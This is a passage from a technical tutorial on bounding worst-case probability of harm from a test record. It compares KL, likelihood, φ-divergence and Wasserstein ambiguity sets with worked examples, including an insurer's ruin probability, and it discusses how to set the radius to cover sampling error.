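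The bound always rises with $p$, so systems compared at the same radius keep their ranking, and a worst-case limit on harm is equivalent to a stricter limit on the nominal probability. But the bound falls much more slowly than $p$ does. If the nominal probability were one in a million instead of 0.002, the upper probability at $r = 0.01$ would still be 0.0016, about 1,600 times the nominal value. This happens because a KL radius restricts the average log-ratio, and a rare event barely affects an average. Anyone who reads $r = 0.01$ as "the deployment distribution is within 1% of the test distribution" will badly underestimate how probable the set allows rare events to be.

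CVaR caps the ratio itself. At $\tau = 0.05$ the cap is 20, and the test record's CVaR of harm was 0.04. Every distribution that respects this cap has a divergence of at most $\log 20$, or about 3, but a KL set with that radius also contains many distributions that exceed it, and the set's upper probability of harm is 0.59. If an analyst has good evidence for a cap on the ratio, converting the cap into a KL radius discards most of that evidence.

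### Harms missing from the record

Suppose the two harmful runs had ended with margins of 2.0. Then $p = 0$, and any $Q$ that gives harm positive probability has infinite divergence from $P$, since $q\log(q/0)$ is infinite. The upper probability of harm is therefore 0 at every finite radius.

This restriction is called absolute continuity. It means $Q$ can give positive probability only to events that have positive probability under $P$. The restriction is a serious fault in a safety bound. A system with a true harm probability of 0.001 completes 1,000 independent runs without harm 37% of the time, and each time the tester would report 0 as the upper probability of harm. Blanchet and Murthy point out that two distributions can produce the same samples with high probability while the divergence between them is infinite. Chen and colleagues, in their work on Wasserstein balls, add that the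 restriction is most serious when outcomes have many dimensions or data are scarce, because the sample is then unlikely to include every possible outcome.

The KL set has a related problem even when the record contains harm. Real margins vary continuously, and a continuous distribution gives probability 0 to any single value, whereas the distributions in a KL set around a record put positive probability on recorded values. As *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) observes, a continuous true distribution therefore lies outside the set. The tester can avoid this by first sorting outcomes into a few categories. With just two categories, harmful and safe, the equation for $q$ and its answer, 0.0111, stay the same. The assumption behind the answer is much weaker, because only the true and recorded probabilities of harm have to be close, not the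 full distributions of margins, but the zero-harm problem remains.

### The likelihood set

Swapping the arguments of the divergence removes that problem. The likelihood set contains every $Q$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \le r.$$

An outcome that never occurred in testing has $p_i = 0$ and contributes nothing to this sum, so $Q$ may give it positive probability, but $Q$ must also give positive probability to every outcome that did occur. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) explain in *From Data to Decisions* that this order of the arguments suits data because every observed outcome must be possible under the distribution that produced it, while some possible outcomes may not have been observed. They also prove that this order is optimal in a precise statistical sense, which bears on the choice of radius.

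A likelihood set gets its name from the relative likelihood of $Q$, which is $e^{-N\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)}$ for $N$ independent runs. A set of radius $r$ therefore contains exactly the distributions whose relative likelihood is at least $e^{-Nr}$. *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems* (2013) takes the worst case over all distributions that make the observed data likely enough in this sense.

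If all $N$ runs are safe, the condition reduces to $-\log(1-q) \le r$, so

$$\overline{P}(H) = 1 - e^{-r}.$$

Now set $r = \log(20)/N$. A distribution then belongs to the set if it gives a clean record a probability of at least 0.05, and for $N = 1{,}000$ the upper probability of harm is 0.003. This is the familiar "rule of three", by which no events in $N$ trials gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/N$. At the same radius, the actual record with its two harmful runs gives 0.0077. (With harms in the record, this radius no longer matches the classical 95% limit exactly, and the right value depends on the statistical argument behind it.)

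At $r = 0.01$ the likelihood set gives the actual record an upper probability of 0.0161, against 0.0111 for the usual order. For a graded loss, the general dual that Kuhn and colleagues prove for φ-divergences simplifies to

$$\overline{E}[f] = \inf_{\eta \ge \sup f}\left\{\eta - e^{-r}\exp\left(E_P[\log(\eta - f)]\right)\right\}.$$

Here $\sup f$ is the largest loss over all possible outcomes, including those nobody has observed. If the loss is unbounded, so is the upper expectation, even when the nominal distribution has light tails. The loss of 2 minus the margin cannot exceed 2, and the formula gives 0.100 for it.

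The analyst thus has to say in advance which outcomes are possible. For a harm indicator, the analyst only has to allow that harm can happen. But a bound on the cost of damage requires a figure for the worst possible damage, which the record does not contain.

### Comparing the φ-divergences

Kuhn and colleagues give a simple test for whether a φ-divergence set includes distributions that put probability on unseen outcomes. It does if $\varphi(s)/s$ levels off as $s$ increases, but not if the ratio grows without limit. When $\varphi(0)$ is infinite, every distribution in the set gives positive probability to every outcome in the record.

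The table shows the results of applying four of these divergences to the test record, and to the same record with its two harmful runs changed to safe ones. The two χ² divergences have a radius of 0.02 because their functions curve twice as sharply at $s = 1$ as the other two. With this adjustment, all four sets give nearly the same bound when the radius is very small.

| Divergence | $\varphi(s)$ | Radius | Upper probability, 2 harms in 1,000 | Upper probability, no harms |
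| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearson χ² | $(s-1)^2$ | 0.02 | 0.0083 | 0 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $s\log s - s + 1$ | 0.01 | 0.0111 | 0 |
| Likelihood | $-\log s + s - 1$ | 0.01 | 0.0161 | 0.0100 |
| Neyman χ² | $(s-1)^2/s$ | 0.02 | 0.0234 | 0.0196 |

The Pearson bound is $p + \sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$ when this is at most 1, and the same formula approximates the other three bounds when the radius is small. Van Parys and colleagues derive the approximation for the likelihood set, showing that, to leading order, the bound exceeds the nominal expectation by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{r}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. The approximation is convenient for common events, but for harm this rare it is too low by a quarter for the KL set and by half for the likelihood set, so it shouldn't replace the exact calculation.

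Total variation is also a φ-divergence. A total variation set can include distributions that give probability to outcomes not seen in testing, and like Huber's contamination set, it suits conditions that the tests did not include.

According to Kuhn and colleagues, the literature often uses "restricted" φ-divergence sets, which exclude unseen outcomes by definition, whatever the divergence. A restricted likelihood set or Neyman set therefore gives a clean record an upper probability of 0, just as the KL set does. The formulas for the two versions differ only in a constraint, which uses the largest possible loss in the unrestricted version and the largest loss with positive nominal probability in the restricted version. An assessor should check which version a developer's code implements, because the same divergence name can refer to either.

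### Smoothed and fitted centres

Another remedy keeps the usual order and changes the nominal distribution so that harm has positive probability from the start. The simplest way to do this is with a Bayesian estimate. For a clean record, the uniform prior gives an estimate of about 0.001, and the KL bound at $r = 0.01$ is then 0.0082. The Jeffreys prior, another standard default, adds half an imaginary run to each category, whereas the uniform prior adds a whole one. It gives an estimate of 0.0005 and a bound of 0.0062. The data are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

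A kernel density estimate replaces each run with a small bump of probability centred on it. Chen and colleagues mention it as a remedy for unseen outcomes, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Kernel Density Estimation and Mean-Entropic Value-at-Risk* builds a φ-divergence set from such estimates. The method is useful for safety because near misses can raise the estimated probability of harm. If the margin is negative inside the unsafe set, a bump centred on a margin of 0.5 can still extend into that set. The estimate depends heavily on the width of the bumps. For the record without harms, normal bumps with a standard deviation of 0.2 give a nominal harm probability of 0.00005, and a standard deviation of 0.4 gives 0.0011. The corresponding KL bounds at $r = 0.01$ are 0.0032 and 0.0085. A width that fits the bulk of the data well may be quite wrong near the edge of the unsafe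 set, where there are few runs or none.

The centre can also be a parametric model or a simulator, in which case the bound depends on which outcomes the model allows and how probable it makes them. The KL bound at $r = 0.01$ around a normal distribution with the record's mean and variance is 0.0004, a fifth of the harm rate that the tester observed. Absolute continuity also restricts sets centred on models. Blanchet and Murthy give the example of a diffusion, a model of continuous random movement over time. Every distribution at finite divergence from it has the same volatility, so a KL set around the model cannot represent uncertainty about volatility, however large the radius.

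The likelihood set needs neither a prior nor a kernel width, but it assumes that runs are independent and limits the total probability of unseen outcomes to $1-e^{-r}$. It also ignores how close the recorded outcomes came to harm. *Optimistic Distributionally Robust Optimization for Nonparametric Likelihood Approximation* (2019) shows that the largest probability such a set gives to an unseen point is the same for every unseen point, regardless of its distance from the data.

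### When reweighting is the right picture

A KL set in the usual order contains distributions in which the same outcomes occur as in testing, but in different proportions. Sometimes the analyst expects exactly this kind of change. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 runs were long tasks, and both harmful runs were among them. The harm rate is then 0.02 for long tasks and 0 for short ones. If users bring more long tasks than the testers did, but each kind of task stays as risky as before, only the mix of long and short tasks is uncertain.

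The analyst can then put the KL set on the mix instead of on the runs. Kuhn and colleagues cite similar work that uses a Neyman set for the mixture weights of a demand distribution with several peaks. At $r = 0.01$, the share of long tasks can rise from 10% to 14.5%, and the upper probability of harm is 0.0029. The radius is also easier to justify. If usage forecasts put the share of long tasks at 30% at most, the radius is 0.154 and the bound is 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.006. The same radius on the individual runs gives a bound of 0.062, about ten times as much, because that set also lets the harmful long tasks become more common relative to the harmless ones.

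The smaller bound depends on the two harm rates, which are estimates. The rate of 0 for short tasks comes from 900 clean runs and needs its own likelihood bound. The smaller bound also assumes that the rates stay the same in deployment, which is often false. A new kind of task has zero weight in the mix, so reweighting cannot add it, and a user who searches for inputs that cause harm changes the harm rate within a task type. A change in conditions might also reduce every margin slightly and turn the eight near misses into harms. A KL set of either order around the raw record treats those eight runs the same as the 950 with margins of 2.0.

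## Bounding harm with a Wasserstein set

Suppose eight more runs in a thousand end in harm in deployment than in testing. These might be the eight near misses, which had a margin of 0.5, or eight of the runs with margins of 2.0. Most testers would expect the near misses to fail first. But the KL divergence from the test record is 0.0161 if the near misses fail and only 0.0081 if the runs with margins of 2.0 do. A KL set with a radius of 0.01 therefore excludes the near-miss failures, even though it includes the less plausible change.

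Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show the same effect with photographs. They compare the grey levels of a low-contrast image with those of the true image and of a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence from the low-contrast image is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL set large enough to contain the true image also contains the dark one. Wasserstein distance takes account of how far apart the grey levels are, so it places the true image closer than the dark one, at 30.7 compared with 84.0, as a viewer would expect.

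### The cost of moving probability

To define the Wasserstein distance, the analyst chooses a ground distance $d(z,z')$ between individual outcomes. In this section, $Z$ stands for the conditions of a run, and $d(Z,H)$ is the run's safety margin.

Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan says how much sand to move from each place in one pile to each place in the other. Formally, it is a joint distribution $\pi$ of a pair $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ has the nominal distribution $P$ and $Z'$ has the other distribution $Q$. Its cost is the average distance moved, and the Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of any plan:

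$$W(Q,P) = \inf_{\pi} E_\pi[d(Z,Z')].$$

Turning the eight near misses into harms moves 0.008 of the probability a distance of 0.5, which gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance 0.004 from $P$. Turning eight distant runs into harms moves the same probability a distance of 2, which gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance 0.016. A Wasserstein set of radius $\theta = 0.01$ contains every $Q$ with $W(Q,P) \le 0.01$, so it includes the first distribution but not the second.

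The set is convex because mixing two transport plans gives a plan for the mixed distribution, with a cost equal to the weighted average of the two plans' costs. The set is also closed, so it is a credal set. Its members can assign probability to conditions that never occurred in testing, and they can be continuous even when the nominal distribution is built from a finite record.

The radius has the same unit as the ground distance. With $\theta = 0.01$, every run may move by 0.01, or 1% of runs may move by 1, or 0.5% may move by 2. This makes the radius easier to interpret than a KL radius, though the two can't be compared numerically. The value 0.01 is illustrative, since the right value depends on the amount of data and how far use may differ from testing.

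### The duality theorem

For a loss $f$ and a radius $\theta > 0$, the upper expectation over the Wasserstein set is

$$\overline{E}[f] = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\theta + E_P\!\left[\sup_{z}\{f(z) - \lambda\, d(Z,z)\}\right]\right\}.$$

As with KL, the search over distributions reduces to a search over one number. The only distribution in the formula is the nominal one, so a tester can evaluate the formula using the test record or samples from a simulator.

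It is easy to see that the right side is an upper bound. Take any $Q$ in the set and a plan that costs at most $\theta$. (If no plan attains the lowest cost, one can come as close to it as necessary.) Then

$$E_Q[f] = E_\pi[f(Z')] \le \lambda\theta + E_\pi[f(Z') - \lambda\, d(Z,Z')],$$

and replacing $Z'$ with the best possible destination for each $Z$ can only increase the last term.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short argument that the smallest of these bounds is exact. Regard the upper expectation as a function of the radius. It is concave, because mixing two distributions mixes both their expected losses and their costs. At any positive radius, a concave function equals the lowest of the straight lines that lie above it. The lowest such line with slope $\lambda$ starts at the height

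$$\sup_Q\{E_Q[f] - \lambda W(Q,P)\}.$$

This problem has a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance instead of a budget. The destination of each bit of probability can therefore be optimized separately, so the height equals the expectation in the duality formula.

The theorem holds for very general losses and nominal distributions, under a technical measurability condition. Earlier proofs needed stronger assumptions. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, for example, assumes that the nominal distribution is the empirical distribution of a finite record, while Blanchet and Murthy, and Gao and Kleywegt, also allow other nominal distributions.

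Now let $f$ be the harm indicator. For a run at $Z$, there are only two sensible choices. It can stay where it is at no cost, or it can move to the nearest unsafe point, which gains 1 and costs $\lambda\, d(Z,H)$. Moving is worthwhile only if $1 - \lambda\, d(Z,H)$ is positive, so

$$\overline{P}(H) = \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\theta + E_P\!\left[(1-\lambda\, d(Z,H))^+\right]\right\},$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with 0. The conditions of a run affect this formula only through its safety margin, so the tester needs nothing from the record except the list of margins.

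At $\theta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$, the test record gives

$$0.01 + 0.002 \times 1 + 0.008 \times 0.5 + 0.040 \times 0 = 0.016.$$

Any other $\lambda$ would also have given a valid bound, though a larger one. With $\lambda = 2$ it is 0.022.

The formula treats a run at distance 0 from the unsafe set as harmful, even if the run is only on the edge of the set and not itself harmful. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case in which every nominal outcome is 0 and every other value counts as harm. The upper probability is 0 at radius 0 and 1 at every positive radius, because an arbitrarily small move turns an outcome of 0 into a harm. If a system normally operates exactly at a permitted limit, and harm means exceeding that limit, its Wasserstein bound will also be 1 at every positive radius.

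### The nearest runs move first

Sorting the runs by margin gives the same upper probability without $\lambda$. With $N$ runs in the record, a radius of $\theta$ allows a total movement of $\theta N$. The worst case uses the shortest moves, as Chen and colleagues explain in their work on Wasserstein balls. The procedure is therefore to move runs into the unsafe set, nearest first, until the total movement reaches $\theta N$. If only part of the last move fits within this limit, the worst-case distribution moves that fraction of the run's probability and leaves the rest in place.

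At $\theta = 0.01$, the test record allows a total movement of 10. Moving the eight near misses uses 4, and the remaining 6 is enough to move six of the runs at 1.0. Together with the two runs that were already harmful, this makes 16 harmful runs in 1,000. The table gives the result for several radii, with the $\lambda$ that attains the minimum in the dual formula.

| Radius | Budget | Runs moved into the unsafe set | Upper probability of harm | $\lambda$ |
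| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2 at 0.5 | 0.004 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 8 at 0.5 and 6 at 1.0 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 8 at 0.5, 40 at 1.0 and 3 at 2.0 | 0.053 | 0.5 |
| 1.944 | 1,944 | all 998 safe runs | 1 | 0 |

In the first three rows, $\lambda$ is the rate at which the upper probability rises with the radius. It equals 1 divided by the margin of the next runs to move. At $\theta = 0.01$, an extra 0.001 of radius therefore adds 0.001 to the bound. The bound reaches 1 at a radius of 1.944 because that is the average margin.

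The near misses now count for more than distant runs. If all eight near misses had ended with margins of 2.0, the upper probability at $\theta = 0.01$ would be 0.012 instead of 0.016. The bound also remains useful when no run causes harm. If the two harmful runs had been safe with margins of 2.0, it would be 0.014, whereas a KL set around the record would give 0.

Chen and colleagues also show that the upper probability of harm is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when the Wasserstein distance needed to move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the runs into the unsafe set is at least the radius $\theta$. For the test record, this distance is 0.004 when $\varepsilon$ is 1%, 0.014 when it is 2%, and 0.044 when it is 5%. A developer and an assessor who disagree about the radius can still agree on these figures. For instance, they can agree that the probability of harm is at most 2% for every distribution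 within 0.014 of the record, and then argue about whether deployment could be further away.

### The enlarged unsafe set

Blanchet and Murthy describe the worst case in another way. If the nominal distribution has no lumps of probability at single distances from the unsafe set, the worst case moves every run within some distance $u$ of harm and no others. The upper probability of harm is then the nominal probability of an enlarged unsafe set:

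$$\overline{P}(H) = P(d(Z,H) \le u), \qquad u = 1/\lambda.$$

The distance $u$ is set so that moving all these runs uses up the budget exactly. We can therefore compute the worst case from nominal probabilities by shifting the threshold for harm.

Suppose a simulator gives a harm probability of 0.002 and spreads margins evenly near the edge of the unsafe set, with 0.2% of runs in every interval of length 0.1. Moving every run within $u$ of the unsafe set into it uses $0.01u^2$ of the radius. At a radius of 0.0001, $u$ is 0.1 and the upper probability is 0.004, twice the nominal value. At four times that radius, $u$ is 0.2 and the upper probability is 0.006. In such cases the increase grows with the square root of the radius, so even a very small radius can raise the upper probability substantially if many runs come close to harm.

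A test record does have groups of runs with the same margin. At $\theta = 0.01$, $1/\lambda$ is 1, and the nominal probability of a margin of 1.0 or less is 0.050. That overstates the bound, because the budget covers only part of the group at 1.0. Blanchet and Murthy therefore move each run in that group with a fixed probability. Moving the near misses uses 0.004 of the budget, which leaves 0.006 for the group at 1.0. Moving the whole group would take 0.040, so the probability is $0.006/0.040 = 0.15$. On average this moves six of the 40 runs, as before.

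### Expected losses

Some losses don't require any optimization. A loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the outcome by a distance $d$ never changes the loss by more than $Ld$. Moving probability by an average distance of $\theta$ then raises the expected loss by at most $L\theta$:

$$\overline{E}[f] \le E_P[f] + L\theta.$$

The graded loss, 2 minus the margin, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, since moving a run a given distance brings it at most that much closer to the unsafe set. Its mean over the test record is 0.056, so its upper expectation at $\theta = 0.01$ is at most 0.066. The bound is exact here because runs can be moved straight towards the unsafe set. Kuhn and colleagues report that it is also exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models.

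The harm indicator has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set. But consider a ramp that equals 1 on the unsafe set and falls steadily to 0 at distance $t$ from it. The ramp is never below the indicator, and its Lipschitz constant is $1/t$. Its Lipschitz bound is

$$E_P\!\left[(1 - d(Z,H)/t)^+\right] + \theta/t,$$

which is the dual formula for harm with $\lambda = 1/t$. So the exact upper probability of harm is the best Lipschitz bound that any such ramp can provide. This also gives a quick check for an assessor who knows only how many runs had margins below some $t$. The ramp is at most 1 on those runs and 0 on all others, so the upper probability is at most their share plus $\theta/t$. In the test record 1% of runs had margins below 1.0, and the check gives 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.020, a little above the exact 0.016.

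The upper expectation is infinite if the loss grows faster than the ground distance. Suppose damage grows with the square of the distance from normal conditions. Moving a fraction $\theta/t$ of the probability by a distance $t$ keeps the distribution in the set and adds about $\theta t$ to the expected loss. With $\theta = 0.01$ and $t$ equal to a million, this adds 10,000, and $t$ has no upper limit. So a Wasserstein bound around a test record can be infinite, unlike a KL bound. The analyst can prevent this by limiting the possible outcomes or by using a transport cost that grows as fast as the loss.

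An upper expectation can be finite even if no distribution attains it. Let every nominal outcome be 0, and let the loss be 0 up to an outcome of 1 and then rise by 1 per unit. Putting probability $\theta/t$ on the outcome $t$ gives an expected loss of $\theta(1 - 1/t)$, which approaches $\theta$ as $t$ grows but never reaches it. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* also uses two-point distributions to show that a worst-case distribution need not exist. The bound is still correct, but a tester who asks the software for the worst-case distribution may get one that puts a tiny probability on an extremely remote outcome.

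### An insurer's probability of ruin

Blanchet and Murthy tested the approach on the example of an insurer that starts with some capital, collects premiums 10% above its expected claims, and receives on average one claim per unit of time for 100 units. The insurer is ruined if its reserve reaches zero within that time. A claim exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-2.2}$ for $x \ge 1$, so a claim can occasionally be enormous. The modeller doesn't know this distribution and has only a sample of claims.

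The nominal distribution is a Brownian motion, a model of continuous random movement, with its mean and variance fitted to the sample. It has convenient formulas for the probability of ruin, but its paths never jump, so it cannot represent the sudden loss from one huge claim. A KL set around it cannot represent that loss either, because every distribution in the set must be absolutely continuous with respect to the Brownian motion, which excludes any process that jumps.

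In this example, each random draw is a whole path of the reserve over time. The transport cost between two paths is their squared distance, which is roughly the square of the largest gap between them. The smallest change that ruins a path is to lower all of it by the smallest reserve it reaches. The enlarged unsafe set therefore contains every path whose reserve falls below a certain level. Under the Brownian model, the probability of this set equals the probability of ruin for an insurer with less starting capital.

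To estimate the radius, Blanchet and Murthy used the fact that the cost of any transport plan is an upper bound on the lowest transport cost. They simulated pairs of paths, constructing each path of claims from a Brownian path so that the two stayed close. They then averaged the squared distance over many pairs and set the radius from a confidence interval for that average.

The table shows their results. The reference is a large-deviation approximation to the true probability of ruin, and it becomes accurate as the starting capital grows.

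| Starting capital | Reduced capital in the worst case | Worst-case ruin probability | Brownian estimate ÷ reference | Worst case ÷ reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 28.23 | 0.2294 | 3.32 | 14.71 |
| 100 | 50.78 | 0.0488 | 0.107 | 12.28 |
| 150 | 62.76 | 0.0184 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10.65 |
| 200 | 69.40 | 0.0102 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10.80 |
| 250 | 74.29 | 0.0065 | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 10.98 |

For a capital of 200, the Brownian model gives a probability of ruin about one twenty-millionth of the reference probability, while the robust bound is about 11 times the reference. To keep the probability of ruin below 1%, the insurer needs a capital of 60 according to the Brownian model and about 200 according to the robust bound. Blanchet and Murthy point out that insurers facing this kind of uncertainty often raise their premiums or capital by a guessed factor of 3 or 4 anyway.

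The Brownian model clearly fails, since no plausible error in the reference could explain a factor of twenty million. The steady factor of about 11 between the bound and the reference is partly luck. Moving probability $q$ by a distance $u$ uses $qu^2$ of the fixed transport budget, so the bound must fall roughly as $1/u^2$ at high capital, as it closely does in the last three rows. The reference falls roughly as $u^{-2.2}$ because of the distribution of claims. If large claims were much rarer, the true probability would fall faster, but the bound would still fall as $1/u^2$ and would soon become far too cautious as capital grew.

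The confidence interval for the radius is also doubtful. Blanchet and Murthy derive it from the central limit theorem, whose usual form requires finite variance. A path with a jump of size $J$ is at least $J/2$ away from any continuous path, so the squared distance has infinite variance when claims follow this distribution. A simulation of moderate length will usually miss the rare, very large claims and so underestimate the radius.

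### What counts as a small change

The ground distance matters as much as the radius, because it determines which changes count as small. Some cases have an obvious unit, such as metres for the gap between two vehicles, but prompts and agent runs have no natural unit. When conditions include several quantities, such as speed, temperature and load, the analyst has to decide, for example, how many degrees are equivalent to one kilometre per hour.

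The rule for combining the quantities can change the margins severalfold. Suppose harm occurs when the deviations of two conditions from their usual values add up to 1. A run with no deviations then has a margin to the unsafe set of 0.71 if distance is measured in a straight line, 1 if it is the sum of the changes, and 0.5 if it is the largest single change. With 100 conditions, the three margins are 0.1, 1 and 0.01. Chen and colleagues give the general formula for a linear safety limit, which divides the gap to the limit by a number that depends on the norm. A radius of 0.01 therefore cannot be interpreted unless the developer also states the ground distance.

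The ground distance should reflect how easily one set of conditions could turn into another. Blanchet and Murthy suggest weighting directions differently if the model is less reliable in some than in others. An insurer with two lines of business could assign shorter distances to changes in the line it understands less well. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also allows infinite distances, which forbid a move. An analyst might use one to encode the assumption that a system tested without network access will never be deployed with it. Every forbidden move can lower the bound, so each one needs its own evidence.

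At the other extreme, the analyst can give every change the same distance of 1. The Wasserstein distance is then the total variation distance, and the upper probability of harm is the nominal probability plus $\theta$, or 0.012 at $\theta = 0.01$, regardless of near misses. This distance is appropriate if the analyst has no idea which changes are likely, but it gives up the main advantage of the Wasserstein set.

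The analyst must also choose the order of the distance. The order-$p$ Wasserstein distance averages $d^p$ instead of $d$ and then takes the $p$-th root. The insurance example used order 2. In the dual formula for harm, $\theta^p$ replaces $\theta$ and $d^p$ replaces $d$. As $p$ grows, long moves count more heavily relative to short ones, and in the limit of infinite order no run may move further than $\theta$. The results for the test record follow.

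| Radius | Order 1 | Order 2 | Infinite order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.0024 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.102 | 0.010 |

Order 1 suits cases where a few runs may differ greatly from anything in testing, so it is very cautious about rare harms. If every run in a record has a margin of 2.0, the order-1 bound is $\theta/2$, and certifying a harm probability of at most one in a million would require a radius of at most 0.000002. Infinite order suits a small disturbance that affects every run, such as a sensor with a known maximum error. With all margins at 2.0, it gives an upper probability of 0 for any radius below 2.0, but a single error above the supposed maximum invalidates the guarantee.

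### When the margins are only estimates

The calculations so far treat the recorded margins as exact. But finding the nearest point of the unsafe set may be very hard, and the tester may know only a lower bound on a margin. Lower bounds are enough for a valid bound on harm. In the dual formula, $(1-\lambda\, d(Z,H))^+$ never decreases as the distance shrinks, so the upper probability of harm computed from lower bounds is at least as large as the one computed from exact margins.

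The test record already relies on this, since it lists every margin above 2.0 as 2.0. At $\theta = 0.01$ the cap makes no difference, because the worst case moves none of those runs. At $\theta = 0.05$ the worst case moves three of them, so the true upper probability may be slightly below 0.053.

Overestimating the margins is dangerous because it makes the upper probability of harm too low, and a common way of estimating them errs in this direction. A tester searches around each run for conditions that cause harm and records the distance to the nearest ones found. The search may have missed closer ones, so this distance is an upper bound on the margin. If the 40 runs recorded at 1.0 were really 0.6 from harm, the budget left after moving the near misses would be enough to move ten of those 40 runs instead of six. The upper probability would then be 0.020 rather than the reported 0.016.

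Lower bounds have to come from knowledge of how the system works. Suppose harm occurs when a measured quantity, such as the clearance around a robot arm, falls to 0, and an engineer can show that this quantity changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. A run in which the quantity never fell below 3 then has a margin of at least 3/4. If the tester cannot establish any lower bound for a run, the only safe value is 0, which counts the run as harmful. If five of the 950 runs at 2.0 were set to 0 for this reason, the upper probability at $\theta = 0.01$ would rise from 0.016 to 0.021.

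## Setting the radius to cover sampling error

The radii used so far were illustrative, but a tester who wants a guarantee has to derive the radius. In the simplest case, deployment matches testing, so every run in both is an independent draw from the same true distribution $P^*$, and the record $P$ differs from $P^*$ only by chance. The tester picks an acceptable chance of error $\eta$, here 0.05, and looks for the smallest radius that keeps the bound valid with probability $1-\eta$.

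### The coverage theorem

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be an ambiguity set computed from the record, and suppose that it contains the true distribution with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the drawing of the runs. Then

$$\Pr\Big(E_{P^*}[\ell(x,Z)] \le \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{A}} E_Q[\ell(x,Z)] \ \text{ for every decision } x\Big) \ge 1-\eta.$$

If $\mathcal{A}$ contains $P^*$, the supremum over $\mathcal{A}$ is at least $E_{P^*}[\ell(x,Z)]$ for every $x$. Since $\mathcal{A}$ contains $P^*$ with probability at least $1-\eta$, the event in the formula also has probability at least $1-\eta$.

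The words "for every decision" matter because people usually choose the decision after looking at the record. A decision that did well on 1,000 runs may have been lucky, so its observed loss tends to be too low, but the theorem holds without a correction for this. As Kuhn and colleagues point out, the minimum worst-case loss bounds the true expected loss of the decision that attains it, with the same confidence. The guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the loss or the list of decisions is.

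Coverage is sufficient but not necessary for a valid bound, because a set can miss $P^*$ and still give a worst-case loss above the true loss. Most methods that improve on the theorem rely on this fact.

### The price of covering a whole distribution

To apply the theorem to a Wasserstein set, the tester needs to know how far a record of $N$ runs is likely to be from the distribution that produced it. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, answer this for conditions described by $d$ numbers. For $d > 2$ and light-tailed conditions, the probability that the distance exceeds a small $\theta$ is at most $C\exp(-cN\theta^d)$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives the radius

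$$\theta = \left(\frac{\log(C/\eta)}{cN}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The constants $C$ and $c$ depend only on $d$ and on how light the tails are. Bounded conditions always have light enough tails. If the conditions are unbounded, the tester has to assume this, because no finite record can establish it. The result holds for every $N$, and by the coverage theorem it applies to every loss, including the harm indicator.

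Because of the exponent $1/d$, halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, or 1,024 times as many runs with ten conditions. For one condition the radius instead shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$, and for two there is an extra logarithmic factor.

No proof could give a rate faster than $N^{-1/d}$ for every distribution. Fournier and Guillin consider conditions spread evenly over a cube, which we can divide into $N$ small cubes with sides proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. After $N$ runs, about 37% of the small cubes are still empty. Most of the probability in an empty cube lies at a distance of order $N^{-1/d}$ from the nearest run, so the Wasserstein distance cannot be of a smaller order. Convergence is faster when the true distribution sits on a few points or on a surface of lower dimension, but to use the faster rate, the tester would have to show that the distribution has this form.

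Fournier and Guillin do not give values for $C$ and $c$. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, gives explicit constants for the mean distance. The table applies these constants to conditions that can differ by at most 1, where the ground distance is the largest difference in any single condition.

| Number of conditions | Bound on the mean distance with 1,000 runs | Runs needed for a bound of 0.1 |
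| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.077 | 590 |
| 3 | 0.372 | 51,000 |
| 5 | 0.525 | 4 million |
| 9 | 0.845 | 220 billion |

These numbers bound the mean distance, so a 95% guarantee requires a slightly larger radius. Replacing one run in the record changes the distance by at most $1/N$, so by McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions of independent draws, adding $\sqrt{\log(20)/(2N)}$ is enough. With 1,000 runs, this adds 0.039.

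Suppose the test record describes a system with five conditions, each with a range of 2. All distances double, so the 95% radius is 2 × (0.525 + 0.039), or 1.13. In the worst case, where the runs nearest to harm move first, this radius can turn more than half the record into harm. The upper probability is then 0.59, which is a valid bound but too high to be useful.

### Reducing the problem to one dimension

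Since only the safety margin matters for harm, the tester can build the Wasserstein set around the distribution of margins. In one dimension the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality says that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, the cumulative distribution functions of the record and the truth differ nowhere by more than

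$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2N}}.$$

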